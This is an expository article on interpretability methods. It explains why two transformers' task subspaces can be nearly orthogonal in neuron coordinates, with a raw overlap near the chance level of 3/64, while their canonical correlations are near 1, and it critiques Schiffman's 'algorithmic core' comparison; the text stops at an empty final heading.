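# Subspace overlap and canonical correlation in neural representations

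## Subspaces, overlap scores and canonical correlations

Subspace overlap and canonical correlation are two ways to measure how similar the internal activity of two neural networks is. An overlap score compares the directions in which the networks carry some piece of information. A canonical correlation compares the signals along those directions while both networks process the same inputs. Overlap can be near 0 even when the canonical correlations are near 1. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, reports an example in two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The two have the same design and learned the same task from different seeds (the seed fixes a training run's random choices). In each transformer, a few directions carry what the task needs. The two sets of directions are nearly at right angles, with an overlap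 of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet activity along one set predicts activity along the other almost perfectly, with canonical correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.927.

Both results can be right, because they concern angles in two different spaces. A little linear algebra is enough to say which.

### The activation matrix and its subspaces

For each input to a network, the d neurons of one layer produce d numbers, which form a vector called the activation. Stacking the activations for n inputs as rows gives the activation matrix X, with n rows and d columns. Each column lists one neuron's responses to all n inputs.

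The table's rows can be treated as n points in a space with one axis per neuron, which is the space most people mean when they talk about directions in a network. Its columns can also be treated as d points in a space with one axis per input, and canonical correlation depends on this second view.

Subtracting each column's mean makes every neuron average zero over the inputs. If X is the centred matrix, its covariance matrix is C = XᵀX/(n − 1). The diagonal of C holds the variance of each neuron, and the entry for neurons i and j is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The variance of the activity along any unit-length direction u is uᵀCu.

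A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. Two directions that are not parallel give a plane through the origin, and three independent ones give a three-dimensional subspace. In Schiffman's networks, the layer has 64 dimensions and the task subspace has three. A basis is a particular set of directions that spans the subspace, and it is orthonormal if its vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. If k vectors are the columns of a d-by-k matrix U, they are orthonormal when UᵀU = I, where I is the identity matrix.

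A subspace has infinitely many bases but only one projector. For example, rotating the two axes of a plane within the plane gives another basis for it. The projector is the d-by-d matrix P = UUᵀ, and multiplying an activation by P keeps the part that lies in the subspace and removes the part orthogonal to it. Replacing U with UR, where R is any k-by-k rotation, changes the basis but not the projector, because RRᵀ = I and so URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ.

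### Principal angles and raw overlap

Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles between them. Björck and Golub (1973) use a recursive definition of these angles in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*. The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. The second, θ₂, is the smallest such angle when each vector must also be orthogonal to the one already chosen from its subspace, and the process continues up to θₖ. For example, a wall and a floor, extended as planes through the line where they meet, have principal angles of 0° and 90° because they share that line and are otherwise perpendicular. Björck and Golub note that the angles are always unique, even when the vectors that attain them are not.

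Nobody has to carry out the search. If U and V are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, form the k-by-k matrix UᵀV, whose entries are the cosines between the vectors of one basis and those of the other. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation; the stretch factors are its singular values. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles:

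cos θᵢ = σᵢ(UᵀV).

Every unit vector in the first subspace has the form Ua for some unit vector a of k coefficients, and every unit vector in the second has the form Vb for some unit vector b. The cosine between them is aᵀ(UᵀV)b. Its maximum over all unit a and b is the largest singular value of UᵀV. Repeating the maximization over vectors perpendicular to those already chosen in each subspace gives the later singular values in order.

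Raw overlap is the mean of the squared cosines:

raw overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ)/k = tr(PQ)/k,

where P = UUᵀ and Q = VVᵀ are the two projectors and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second form holds because the squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, which for UᵀV equals tr(UᵀVVᵀU), and the trace allows one to move the last factor to the front. The score has a concrete meaning. Pick a random unit vector in one subspace and project it onto the other: raw overlap is the share of squared length that survives on average. At 0.027, less than three per cent survives. The wall and the floor score (1 + 0)/2, or one half.

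Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, illustrate the trace with two subspaces spanned by coordinate axes. In this case, tr(PQ) is the number of axes the subspaces share. For example, if one is spanned by axes 1, 2 and 3 and the other by axes 3, 4 and 5, they share one axis, so tr(PQ) is 1 and the raw overlap is one third.

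Raw overlap does not depend on the choice of basis, because P and Q do not, but the cosine between individual basis vectors does. For example, two perpendicular unit vectors form a basis for a plane, and rotating both within the plane by an angle φ gives another basis for the same plane. The cosine between the first vectors of the two bases is cos φ, as is the cosine between the second vectors. At φ = 90° both cosines are zero, so comparing the vectors pair by pair would suggest that the plane has nothing in common with itself. The matrix UᵀV is a rotation here, so all its singular values are 1 and raw overlap is 1 for every φ. The same problem arises in real analyses. Principal component analysis orders directions by the variance they carry, so it leaves the basis undetermined wherever two directions have equal variance. Where the variances are merely close, a small change in the data can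 rotate the axes by a large angle.

A projector also treats every direction in its subspace equally, whether the direction carries most of the variance or almost none. Whether this is desirable depends on the purpose, but it does change results. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared tr(PQ) with an older measure, the Composition Score, which gives more weight to directions along which the weight matrices are large. They applied both to the attention heads of GPT2-small, an early language model; a head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. Over all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, the rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.84 and 0.89 for each of the three kinds of connection they examined. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, which are the ones a researcher would single out for study, the correlations fell to between −0.25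 and 0.19. tr(PQ) was better at identifying heads with a known role in one test task, but that is weak evidence for preferring it in general.

Raw overlap compares axis 5 of one space with axis 5 of the other, so it also requires that matching axes mean the same thing. This is true within a single network, and Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) relied on it in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained a transformer on sequences built from five independent hidden processes and used an overlap score from 0 to 1 to measure how far the network kept the five apart. The subspaces for the five processes overlapped substantially at the start. During training the overlaps fell markedly for all ten pairs, but only in the first two principal components of each subspace, which is consistent with the network giving each process its own plane. Matching axes need not mean the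 same thing in two networks trained from different seeds, because nothing in the training ties neuron 5 of one to neuron 5 of the other.

### Chance overlap

A raw overlap needs a baseline, because two subspaces that have nothing to do with each other do not score zero. Hold Q fixed and draw the other subspace at random, with no direction favoured. The average of P over many draws must then treat all directions alike, so it is a multiple of the identity matrix, and since every P has trace k the multiple is k/d. The average of tr(PQ) is therefore (k/d)·k, and after division by k the average raw overlap, the chance overlap, is

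chance overlap = k/d.

Chance overlap is large in a small space. Two random planes in three dimensions have an average overlap of 2/3. Their overlap cannot be below 1/2, because any two planes through the origin share at least a line. A score of 0.6 is therefore slightly below the average for unrelated planes.

In a large space, the chance overlap is small and varies very little. The weight matrices of a head in GPT2-small span 64 of 768 dimensions, so the chance overlap is 64/768, or about 0.083. Yamagiwa and colleagues also derive the variance of tr(PQ) for random subspaces, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.0017 for the raw overlap. A raw overlap of 0.10 between two heads is therefore about ten standard deviations above chance, even though it looks close to zero. For Schiffman's three dimensions out of 64, the chance overlap is 0.047, so 0.027 is no more than one would expect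 from unrelated subspaces.

Random subspaces are not always the right comparison. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that even the kind of weight pairing closest to their formula had a visibly different spread from the predicted one, and they advise caution with significance tests based on the formula. Shai and colleagues instead took their baseline from an ensemble of randomly initialised networks. This takes more work, but it keeps any structure that the architecture and inputs impose before learning.

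There is a further trap in reading published numbers. Authors who write of the overlap or similarity of subspaces do not all summarise the principal angles in the same way. Schiffman's pair has angles of 78.4°, 79.6° and 85.4°, and the same three angles yield all of the following:

| Summary of the three angles | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest cosine | 0.20 |
| Root of the mean squared cosine | 0.16 |
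| Mean cosine | 0.15 |
| Sum of squared cosines, tr(PQ) | 0.08 |
| Mean squared cosine (raw overlap) | 0.027 |

The top and bottom rows describe the same networks with different summaries. The baseline also depends on the summary. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have a raw overlap of about 0.083, but random-matrix theory puts their largest cosine a little above 0.5, because it is the maximum of 64 cosines. A value of 0.5 would therefore be unremarkable as a largest cosine but very high as a raw overlap. If the two subspaces have different dimensions, the number of angles equals the smaller dimension, and the reader also needs to know which dimension the overlap is divided by.

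### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares layers from two networks using their activations on the same n inputs. These activations form two matrices, X and Y, where row i of each comes from input i. The layers can have different numbers of neurons, in which case raw overlap is undefined. To compare two subspaces rather than whole layers, one can replace X and Y with XU and YV, the coordinates of the activations within each subspace.

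A linear readout is a weighted sum of neurons. With weights a, it turns the activation for each input into one number, so n inputs give a list of n numbers, Xa. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the readout Xa of the first network and the readout Yb of the second that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next most correlated pair whose readouts are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. The correlations of these pairs, from largest to smallest, are the canonical correlations.

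1. Centre both matrices, so that every column has mean zero.
2. Whiten each matrix separately. Multiply X by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix, and call the result X̃; do the same for Y to obtain Ỹ. In geometric terms, rotate the activations to axes along which their activity is uncorrelated, divide by the standard deviation along each axis, and rotate back. (Directions with no variance at all have to go first, since one cannot divide by zero.) The columns of X̃ are now uncorrelated with one another and each has variance 1.
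3. Form the cross-covariance of the whitened matrices, K = X̃ᵀỸ/(n − 1), and take its singular values. These are the canonical correlations.

The third step works for the same reason as the formula for principal angles. After whitening, every readout with unit-length weights has variance 1, so the covariance of two such readouts is their correlation. For unit-length weights a and b, this correlation is aᵀKb, and its largest possible value is the largest singular value of K. Mapping the corresponding singular vectors back through the whitening gives the two readouts' weights on the original neurons. Singular values are never negative, so CCA also scores a perfect anticorrelation as 1, since flipping the sign of one readout makes it a perfect correlation.

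Whitening amplifies the weak directions and shrinks the strong ones until all have the same variance. As a result, a signal that makes up a thousandth of a layer's activity can produce a canonical correlation of 1 as easily as the dominant signal can. Several later variants of CCA drop or down-weight such weak directions. Raw overlap also ignores magnitude, so this property does not distinguish it from plain CCA.

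### Canonical correlations as angles between column spaces

The columns of the whitened matrix X̃ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so X̃ᵀX̃/(n − 1) = I, and the columns divided by √(n − 1) form an orthonormal basis. Each column is a list of n numbers, one per input, so this basis spans a subspace of the space of inputs. That subspace is the column space of the centred matrix X, which is the set of all response patterns over the n inputs that some linear readout of the network can produce. The same holds for Ỹ. The matrix K is therefore the product of two orthonormal bases, as UᵀV was, and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces.

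Canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the column spaces of the two data matrices. Camille Jordan described the angles between subspaces in 1875, and Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlations in 1936. Björck and Golub later gave accurate numerical methods that compute both in the same way, using orthonormal bases and singular values.

For Schiffman's pair, the angles between the task subspaces in neuron coordinates are 78.4°, 79.6° and 85.4°. The canonical correlations are 0.999, 0.999 and 0.927, which correspond to angles of roughly 3°, 3° and 22° in the space of inputs. The two 3° figures are imprecise because the cosine hardly changes near 0°, so any angle from about 2° to 3° has a cosine that rounds to 0.999. Björck and Golub compute small angles from sines for this reason.

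A small angle in the space of inputs means that two response patterns rise and fall together from one input to the next, regardless of which neurons produced them or how those neurons were combined. A direction in neuron coordinates specifies a way of combining neurons, while a direction in the space of inputs is a pattern of responses. Two networks can produce the same pattern by combining their neurons in very different ways.

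Overlap in the space of inputs also has a chance level, which depends on the number of inputs, n. Centring removes one dimension from this space, leaving n − 1. If X and Y each hold k columns of independent Gaussian noise, their column spaces are random k-dimensional subspaces of the centred space, and by the same argument that gave k/d, their average squared canonical correlation is k/(n − 1). For k = 50, this is 0.005 with 10,000 inputs and 0.51 with 100. With 51 inputs, both column spaces fill the whole centred space, so every canonical correlation equals 1 whatever the two networks have learned.

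## How two representations can share no directions and still correlate perfectly

With just four neurons and two variables, two representations can have a raw overlap of 0 and canonical correlations of exactly 1. The example below and all its variations later in this section use invented numbers that keep the arithmetic short.

### A constructed example with four neurons

Suppose that a task depends on two variables, z₁ and z₂, each of which is either 1 or −1. There are four inputs, one for each combination of signs, so the variables are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1. (This divides by n. Dividing by n − 1 would multiply every covariance by the same factor, which cancels out of every correlation.)

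Network A carries z₁ on neuron 1 and z₂ on neuron 2. Network B carries 2z₁ + z₂ on neuron 3 and z₁ + z₂ on neuron 4. In each network, the other neurons are silent.

| Input | z₁ | z₂ | Network A, neurons 1 to 4 | Network B, neurons 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −1, 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1, −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −3, −2 |

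The last two columns are the activation matrices X and Y. The raw overlap uses the axes of neurons 1 and 2 as the basis U and those of neurons 3 and 4 as the basis V. Each entry of UᵀV is the dot product of two different axes, so all four entries are 0. Both principal angles are therefore 90° and the raw overlap is 0. Chance overlap is 2/4, or 0.5, so these subspaces are much further apart than two random planes in the same space usually are.

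For the canonical correlations, drop the silent neurons and write down the covariances of the others:

```
        [ 1  0 ]           [ 5  3 ]            [ 2  1 ]
C_A  =  [ 0  1 ]    C_B =  [ 3  2 ]    C_AB =  [ 1  1 ]
```

C_A and C_B are the covariance matrices of networks A and B, and C_AB contains the covariances between A's neurons (rows) and B's neurons (columns). The 5, for example, is the variance of 2z₁ + z₂, which is 4 + 1. C_AB is also the matrix that mixes the variables in network B, so we call it M.

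Whitening network A changes nothing, because C_A is already the identity. Whitening network B requires the inverse square root of C_B. Since M² = C_B and M is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, M is the square root of C_B and M⁻¹ is the inverse square root. The whitened cross-covariance is then K = MM⁻¹ = I, and its singular values, the canonical correlations, are both 1.

The table confirms this. Neuron 3 minus neuron 4 equals z₁ on every input, and twice neuron 4 minus neuron 3 equals z₂. Comparing individual neurons would have missed the exact match, because the highest correlation between a neuron in A and a neuron in B is 0.89, for A's neuron 1 and B's neuron 3.

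### The general statement

Let Z be a centred n-by-k matrix that holds the values of k variables on n inputs, with linearly independent columns. Let the centred activations of the two networks be X = ZF and Y = ZG, where F and G have k rows and one column per neuron. Row i of F gives the weight of variable i on each neuron in the first network. If F and G both have rank k, all k canonical correlations equal 1, however each network mixes the variables across its neurons.

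We can prove this by comparing column spaces. Every column of X = ZF is a combination of the columns of Z, so the column space of X lies inside that of Z. Because F has rank k, it has a right inverse, a matrix F⁺ with FF⁺ = I. Then XF⁺ = ZFF⁺ = Z, so every column of Z is a combination of the columns of X, and the two column spaces are equal. The same argument applies to Y, so X and Y have the same column space. The principal angles between a space and itself are all 0°, so the canonical correlations are all 1.

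The proof doesn't depend on the angle between the two subspaces in neuron coordinates. That angle depends on the rows of F and G, which we can tilt freely. For example, suppose the second network represents z₁ along neuron 1's axis rotated by θ towards neuron 3's, and z₂ along neuron 2's axis rotated by θ towards neuron 4's. The raw overlap is then cos²θ, which falls from 1 to 0 as θ goes from 0° to 90°, while both canonical correlations stay at 1.

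The rank condition matters. Suppose network B carried z₁ + z₂ on both neurons and had lost the difference between the variables. Its activity would vary along only one direction, and CCA would return a single correlation of 1. The mean canonical correlation would then be 1 even though network B had lost half the information, so it helps to check how many correlations went into the mean.

Trained networks need not be linear images of the same variables, but there are conditions under which they must be. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that score each possible output y for an input x by a dot product f(x)ᵀg(y) and turn the scores into probabilities. Language models that predict the next word are usually of this type, with f(x) as the last hidden layer. Suppose two such models, with last layers f and f′ of the same width,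 assign identical probabilities. Then the log-ratio of the probabilities of any two outputs is also identical, which gives

(g(y₁) − g(y₂))ᵀ f(x) = (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))ᵀ f′(x).

Each pair of outputs gives one such equation. If the outputs give as many independent equations as f has dimensions, one can solve for f′(x), which equals a fixed invertible matrix times f(x). By the argument above, the canonical correlations between the two last layers are then all 1.

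Real models meet these conditions only approximately. Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction on two small networks with a two-dimensional layer and 18 output classes, and the mean canonical correlation rose to its maximum during training. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found much higher correlations in the last layer than in three earlier ones. The theorem does not strictly cover the GPT-2 models, because they have different widths and assign different probabilities, but the higher correlations in the last layer are consistent with it.

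### Adding noise

Real activations also contain variation that the two networks do not share. Suppose that the readout of z₁ from network A has added noise of variance 0.1, and that the readout from network B has independent noise of the same variance. The noise terms are uncorrelated with each other and with z₁, so the covariance of the readouts is still 1, while each variance rises to 1.1. Their correlation is

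1/√(1.1 × 1.1) = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91.

The same holds for z₂, so both canonical correlations fall to 0.91, while the raw overlap remains 0. If each readout has noise variance s, the correlation is 1/(1 + s). The lowest canonical correlation in Schiffman's pair is 0.927, which under this simple model would require noise of about 8 per cent of the signal variance in each network.

Noise in the active neurons lowers the canonical correlations. If each active neuron has independent noise of variance 0.1, the correlations are 0.95 and 0.73. The mixing matrix M stretches one combination of the variables by a factor of 2.62 and shrinks another by a factor of 0.38. The shrunken combination has a variance of about 0.15 in network B, not much larger than the noise, so its correlation is the lower of the two. A mixture that shrank it further would lower that correlation more. The proof that any invertible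 mixture gives correlations of 1 holds only without noise. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) make the related point that CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when some directions of a layer vary far more than others.

### The same neurons with unrelated variables

Two representations can also share all their directions and be uncorrelated. Suppose both networks use neurons 1 and 2, but A carries z₁ and z₂ while B carries two other variables, w₁ and w₂. There are sixteen inputs, one for each combination of the four signs, so all four variables are uncorrelated. The bases U and V are the same, so UᵀV is the identity and raw overlap is 1. Every covariance between A's neurons and B's neurons is 0, so K is the zero matrix and both canonical correlations are 0.

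Four inputs would not have been enough, because centring leaves only three dimensions. The two column spaces would then have shared a line, and one canonical correlation would have been 1.

The overlap is always 1 if the subspaces fill the whole layer. If each network used all four neurons to represent four variables, both projectors would be the identity, whatever the variables were.

### Two directions in one network

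The same split between geometry and activity appears within a single network. Two directions u and v define two readouts of the same activations. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations (often written Σ), the readouts have covariance uᵀCv and variances uᵀCu and vᵀCv, so their correlation is

corr(u, v) = uᵀCv / √((uᵀCu)(vᵀCv)).

The cosine between u and v is the same expression with C replaced by the identity matrix. It does not depend on the data, and it equals the correlation for every pair of directions only if activity varies equally in all directions. *CDPA* (2019) draws the same contrast between principal angles, which use the dot product, and CCA, which uses the covariance.

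In network B, perpendicular directions can have strongly correlated readouts. The covariance matrix of its active neurons, C_B, has variances 5 and 2 and covariance 3. If u is the axis of neuron 3 and v is the axis of neuron 4, their cosine is 0, but their readouts have a correlation of 3/√(5 × 2), or about 0.95.

The same network also contains the reverse case. The readout of z₁ has weights (1, −1) on neurons 3 and 4, and the readout of z₂ has weights (−1, 2). These directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.95, but the readouts' outputs have a correlation of 0 because they recover two uncorrelated variables.

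Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use this formula to compare trained probes, which are classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. They point out that the more familiar Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse covariance matrix because it compares data points rather than readout weights. In network B, raising z₁ by one unit moves the activation on neurons 3 and 4 by (2, 1), but the weights that read z₁ are (1, −1), which is a different direction. Raising z₂ by one unit moves the activation by (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.95 with (2, 1). Weighting by C⁻¹ makes the cosine between these two movements 0, just as weighting by C makes the cosine between the two readouts 0.

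### When raw overlap is meaningful

Within one network the axes match, so if the subspace one component writes to overlaps with the subspace a later component reads from, the later component receives part of what the earlier one wrote. This is why Yamagiwa and colleagues could use overlap to find related attention heads.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts, such as months, and locates a 16-dimensional subspace for each variable in each task. It measures the similarity between two subspaces by the mean cosine of their principal angles, with a baseline from 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. For the variable that holds the answer, the similarity between tasks rises around layers 16 to 20, well above the baseline. This is good evidence that the tasks share directions in those layers, but it does not show that the activity along those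 directions is the same.

Two independently trained networks have no such common axes. In the four-neuron example, renumbering network B's neurons and moving their connections with them doesn't change what the network computes. Its two active neurons can occupy any of six pairs of positions. One pair matches network A's and gives a raw overlap of 1, four share one position with it and give 0.5, and one shares none and gives 0. The average is 0.5, which is the chance overlap. All six versions are the same network, so the score depends only on the numbering.

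Which changes of basis leave a network's output unchanged depends on the layer. Where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, one can reorder the neurons, but a general rotation would change the result. In many transformers, the main stream of activations between layers can be rotated, because RMSNorm divides each activation vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation doesn't change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses such rotations to align networks. Inside an attention head, the query and key weights, which determine how strongly one position in a text draws on another, allow any invertible change of basis. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix T and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the products of queries and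 keys the same. Overlaps between heads in one network also stay the same, because T only changes the basis of each subspace.

Training does little to favour any one of these equivalent versions. Kornblith and colleagues note that if the initial weights have no preferred direction, applying a fixed rotation to the activations does not change the distribution of training runs under gradient descent. If every rotation of a layer is equally likely, the average overlap between two independent runs is k/d, even if both learn the same thing. The argument is only approximate for most transformers because they are usually trained with Adam, which scales each coordinate separately.

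In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by an independent researcher, McCann (2026) fitted rotations between separately trained copies of the 70-million-parameter language model Pythia. The rotations' distance from the identity matched the value expected for a random rotation, √(2d), to within 0.1 per cent. A renumbering that leaves no neuron in place has exactly the same distance, so this measure alone cannot distinguish the two. McCann also found that the eigenvalues were indistinguishable from those of random rotations. Whether the copies differ by a random rotation or by such a renumbering, raw overlap between their original coordinates would be uninformative.

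Networks fine-tuned from the same trained checkpoint are an intermediate case. They start with the same neurons in the same order, and fine-tuning may preserve this correspondence. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relies on this when it analyses fine-tuned models with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Earlier work had found that such dictionaries transfer well from base models to their instruction-tuned versions.

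Even models with a common starting point may not have comparable coordinates. McCann reports that rotations also account for differences between checkpoints of a single training run. It is therefore better to test whether the coordinates still match, for instance by pairing them according to their activity. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) does this for a base model and a mathematics model descended from it. In the best pairing, 96.2 per cent of coordinates were paired with the same-numbered coordinate in the other model, so comparing axis 5 with axis 5 is reasonable here. But the median absolute correlation between paired coordinates was only 0.30, so a typical coordinate explains about 9 per cent of the variance of its match. Subspaces of these two models could therefore overlap highly while their activity differs considerably, as in the constructed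 case with unrelated variables.

### Identical up to an invertible linear map

Anyone who claims that two networks from independent runs have "identical subspaces" has to specify which differences they are ignoring. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) treats two representations as equivalent if a transformation from a chosen group turns one into the other, at least approximately. The group might contain only renumberings of the neurons, all rotations, or all invertible linear maps, and each choice ignores more differences than the one before.

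Canonical correlations of 1 establish the loosest of these equivalences. If XU and YV are the coordinates of the activations within two k-dimensional subspaces, and all k canonical correlations are 1, then there is an invertible k-by-k matrix W such that

YV = XUW

on the centred data. In the four-neuron example, W is the mixing matrix M. Every linear readout of one network then has a counterpart in the other with the same output on every input, even though the two subspaces have no direction in common.

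A rotation alone cannot turn network A's activity into network B's, because rotations preserve distances. Inputs 1 and 4 are 2.8 units apart in network A but 7.2 apart in network B, and inputs 2 and 3 are 2.8 apart in A but 2 apart in B. Kornblith and colleagues argue that such differences in scale matter. They found that networks trained from different starting weights have similar large principal components, and whitening discards which components are large. Their objection is valid when distances between inputs are of interest, but it does not affect the claim that the same variables are linearly available in both networks.

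Transferring a direction from one network to the other also requires the map W. Network A's readout of z₁ puts a weight of 1 on neuron 1. If this readout is applied unchanged to network B, it returns 0 for every input, because neuron 1 is silent there. The converted readout puts a weight of 1 on neuron 3 and −1 on neuron 4, and it returns z₁ exactly.

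## Three transformers trained on the same Markov chain

The two transformers with an overlap of 0.027 belong to a set of three that Schiffman trained on a task simple enough to solve by hand. This makes it possible to check what the extracted subspaces contain and to work out how similar they would have looked if the networks had learned nothing.

### The chain and the networks

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. Schiffman's chain has four states arranged in a ring. At each step the chain stays where it is with probability 0.75 or moves to the next state with probability 0.25, and state 4 leads back to state 1. In the transition matrix, the rows are the current state and the columns the next:

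```
      [ 0.75  0.25  0     0    ]
T  =  [ 0     0.75  0.25  0    ]
      [ 0     0     0.75  0.25 ]
      [ 0.25  0     0     0.75 ]
```

All four states are equally common in the long run. The networks receive the states directly as four tokens, so the current token contains all the information useful for predicting the next one. The best guess is always that the current token will repeat, which is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a predictor that ignores the current token.

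Each transformer has one layer and produces a 64-number state at every position in the sequence. Schiffman trained all three with 40 passes through 3,000 sequences of 32 tokens, but from independent seeds. According to *Attention with Markov*, single-layer transformers can learn the transition probabilities of such chains directly, but often get stuck at a solution that predicts each token at its overall frequency. That solution would have given an accuracy of about 0.25 here, but all three networks reached 0.748.

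The weights of the three networks have a cosine similarity near zero, which Schiffman takes as a sign that the runs diverged widely. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two long lists of unrelated numbers centred on zero almost always have a cosine similarity near zero, and renumbering the neurons of a single network can make its weights look unrelated to the original ones.

### Extracting the cores

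Schiffman's method, Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE), selects directions along which the activity varies a lot and to which the output is sensitive. These directions span a subspace called the "algorithmic core". The procedure has five steps.

1. Record the state for each of N test inputs and centre the result. This gives the activation matrix X, with N rows and 64 columns.
2. Differentiate the network's four logits with respect to the state. (The logits are the scores that the network turns into probabilities, one per token.) Each input yields four gradients, and each gradient is a direction in activation space along which one logit rises fastest. Stack them all as the rows of a matrix J, with 4N rows and 64 columns.
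3. Multiply to get XJᵀ. Each entry is the dot product of one activation with one gradient, so a direction contributes much only if the activations vary along it and the logits respond to it.
4. Take the singular value decomposition of XJᵀ and keep the leading left singular vectors, enough of them to account for 99.9 per cent of the total energy (ordinarily the sum of the squared singular values). Each vector is a list of N numbers, a response pattern over the inputs.
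5. Multiply Xᵀ by these patterns. Each product is a weighted sum of activations, and so a direction in the 64-dimensional space. An orthonormal basis Q of these directions gives the core's projector, P = QQᵀ.

With thousands of inputs, XJᵀ would be very large, so ACE instead uses two 64-by-64 matrices, XᵀX for the activity and JᵀJ for the sensitivity. These give the same subspace, except for the effect of a small constant that keeps the computation stable.

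The core consists of directions in which the activity moves, which can differ from the directions the output layer reads. Schiffman works out the simplest case, where the only output is a sum of neurons with fixed weights w. Every gradient then equals w, so the core is the single direction XᵀXw, which is proportional to the covariance matrix times w. In network B of the four-neuron example, z₁ has readout weights (1, −1). Multiplying these by C_B gives (2, 1), the direction in which the activation moves when z₁ changes.

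Keeping only the core is a meaningful test of the core because it can change the logits. Where the logits are a linear function of the state, keeping only the span of the output weights would leave every logit unchanged, so that test could not fail.

### Keeping and removing the core

The core had three dimensions in all three networks. Schiffman calls a core sufficient if the network still performs the task when each activation h is replaced with Ph, its projection onto the core. A core is necessary if performance falls to about chance when h is replaced with h − Ph, which removes only that projection.

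| Network | Intact | Core only | Core removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.261 |
| 2 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.237 |
| 3 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.247 |

Keeping only three dimensions preserves the full accuracy, while keeping only the other 61 gives accuracy no better than chance. In a later control, removing a random three-dimensional subspace left the accuracy at 0.75, so the drop to chance depends on which three dimensions are removed.

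Accuracy is a coarse measure on this task, because a network that always repeated the current token, without estimating how likely a move was, would also score 0.75. The ablations therefore show that the network uses the core to tell the four tokens apart, but not that the core encodes the right probabilities.

The task largely determines the size of the core. Each model outputs four logits, and adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities, so only three independent differences between logits matter.

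### Comparing the three cores

Schiffman then compared the cores in pairs. The last column, the mean of the three canonical correlations, follows from the others.

| Pair | Raw overlap | Principal angles | Canonical correlations | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.027 | 78.4°, 79.6°, 85.4° | 0.999, 0.999, 0.927 | 0.975 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.031 | 76.4°, 80.1°, 85.2° | 0.999, 0.999, 0.949 | 0.982 |
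| 2 and 3 | 0.027 | 76.0°, 81.5°, 88.7° | 0.999, 0.999, 0.958 | 0.985 |

The paper's text gives the mean canonical correlation as "near 0.99", which is slightly too high. The third correlation accounts for nearly all of the mean's shortfall from 1.

Schiffman describes the cores as nearly orthogonal and, in the discussion, as evidence of "substantial representational drift". The paper's table of overlaps omits the chance level, which is 3/64, or 0.047. The variance formula of Yamagiwa and colleagues gives a standard deviation of about 0.021 for random subspaces of this size, so all three observed overlaps are less than one standard deviation below chance. A squared cosine of 3/64 corresponds to an angle of 77.5°.

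Arbitrary coordinates would therefore produce nearly orthogonal subspaces. The angles are not evidence that the networks solved the task differently or drifted apart. Each network started from its own random weights, so they had no common position to drift from. An overlap of 0.11 or more, three standard deviations above chance, would have been more interesting, because something would have had to align the coordinates.

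### Four tokens in three dimensions

The canonical correlations also need a baseline. A simple argument, which is not part of Schiffman's analysis, suggests that this baseline could be very high on this task. If each network's state depended only on the current token, the network would have only four distinct activation vectors, however long the test sequences were. After centring, these four points would span at most three dimensions.

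If we choose a three-dimensional subspace in each of two such networks, all three canonical correlations equal 1 as long as the four projected points in each subspace do not all lie in one plane. The three coordinates in each subspace are then linearly independent functions of the current token, so the general statement about linear images of shared variables applies, with Z as any three columns that encode the token.

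The argument does not depend on training. It would almost certainly hold for four tokens with random embeddings, and for almost any three-dimensional subspace of the 64 dimensions. Four distinct inputs leave only three dimensions after centring, so any two three-dimensional column spaces are the same, just as with 50 dimensions and 51 inputs. Repeating the inputs thousands of times adds no dimensions. Canonical correlation would therefore be near its maximum here whatever the two networks had learned, which is a small case of a general result about layers with many neurons and few inputs.

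In the twelve networks that Schiffman trained for the control experiments, the first three principal components held 89 per cent of the variance, compared with 100 per cent for four exact points. Reaching 99.9 per cent took 43 to 46 components. The variation outside the first three components presumably reflects earlier tokens and the position in the sequence. Only a measurement can determine how far it pulls the baseline below 1.

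### Null controls on twelve seeds

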